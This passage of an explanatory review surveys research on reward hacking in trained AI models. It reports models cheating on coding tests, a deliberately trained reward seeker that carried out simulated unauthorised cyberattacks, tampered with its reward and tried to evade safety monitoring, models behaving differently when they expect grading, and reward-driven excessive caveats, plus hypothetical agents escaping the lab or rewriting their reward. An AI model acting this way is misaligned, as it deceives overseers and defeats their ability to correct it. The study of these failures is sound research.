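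Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a program could pass by, for example, exiting before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned on a combined score from ten measures. Models trained with the prompt also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward function was identical, so this is good evidence that context matters. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models.

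Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. A model can therefore express the belief its developers wanted and still become misaligned when it is later rewarded for cheating.

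Earlier training can also do harm by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that if just 1 percent of the examples a model imitates contain cheating, the cheating can reappear during reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in place but hidden until a particular context triggers it.

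### Reward seekers and bundles of habits

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), it had not behaved this dangerously before the training.

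The researchers concluded that the model appeared to seek reward within the current task. They found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the task, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) adds that the model refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said the answer would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

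This is some of the best evidence that training can produce an agent that aims at reward, but the researchers chose environments that favoured such an agent. The evidence from ordinary models is less direct. OpenAI found that o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen as reinforcement learning went on. A model could do this because it aims at reward, or because reasoning about the grader has helped it in the past.

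*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of the odd behaviour in everyday use comes from miscellaneous habits that were presumably rewarded in training. Astral Codex Ten explains that a model may keep writing in a clickbait style after a user has repeatedly asked it to stop, which wouldn't make sense if it were trying to please the user. One response is that growing evidence from many models contradicts the argument.

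A model may also behave differently depending on whether it expects to be graded. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* shifted the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B in the direction associated with automatic grading rather than evaluation by a person. This changed how often the model lied, acted violently and hacked rewards, though the researchers aren't sure how to interpret the result. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests measuring how far a model favours the grader's preferences over its developers' intentions. This requires cases where the two conflict.

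### When should reward stop correcting the agent?

Designers also have to decide how long reward should keep changing an agent's goals, a problem Byrnes raises for built-in drives too. A CoinRun agent that stopped learning after its first training would keep running to the wall, although training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere could have corrected it. But an agent that keeps learning may come to exploit the reward function's errors. Byrnes gives the extreme example of an agent rewarded for human approval that kidnaps people's families to get it.

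With a perfect reward function, designers could let the agent keep learning, but some corrections would still come too late. If the agent copies itself out of the laboratory or rewrites its reward function, penalizing it afterwards may have no effect.

If the reward function is imperfect, developers would want to stop training after the agent has learned the intended goal and before it learns to exploit the errors. They can't identify that moment from the reward, which may rise throughout. Anthropic had to make such a decision in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) recounts that the model had learned to add too many caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave it points for them. It also wrote comments to a reviewer in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a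 version from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

That worked because people noticed the problem. In April, Anthropic paused changes to its production environments for about a month to check them and found problems in more than 10 percent. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic has since written that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

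Byrnes thinks stopping all learning about goals after a fixed time is too crude. The agent would keep discovering new things and have to work out how its old goals applied to them, as de Blanc's agent did when its corridor turned out to have a fifth place. He is more interested in pausing only some of the learning in some situations, as he believes the brain does with compassion when nobody else is present, but he has no full solution.

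He has also asked why designers who could write the right motivation in code would use it as a reward. They could put it directly into the agent's planner, so the agent wouldn't need to learn the goal from rewards. LeCun's design does this for the outcomes the planner predicts, but for anything further ahead it relies on a learned critic, like the CoinRun agent's.
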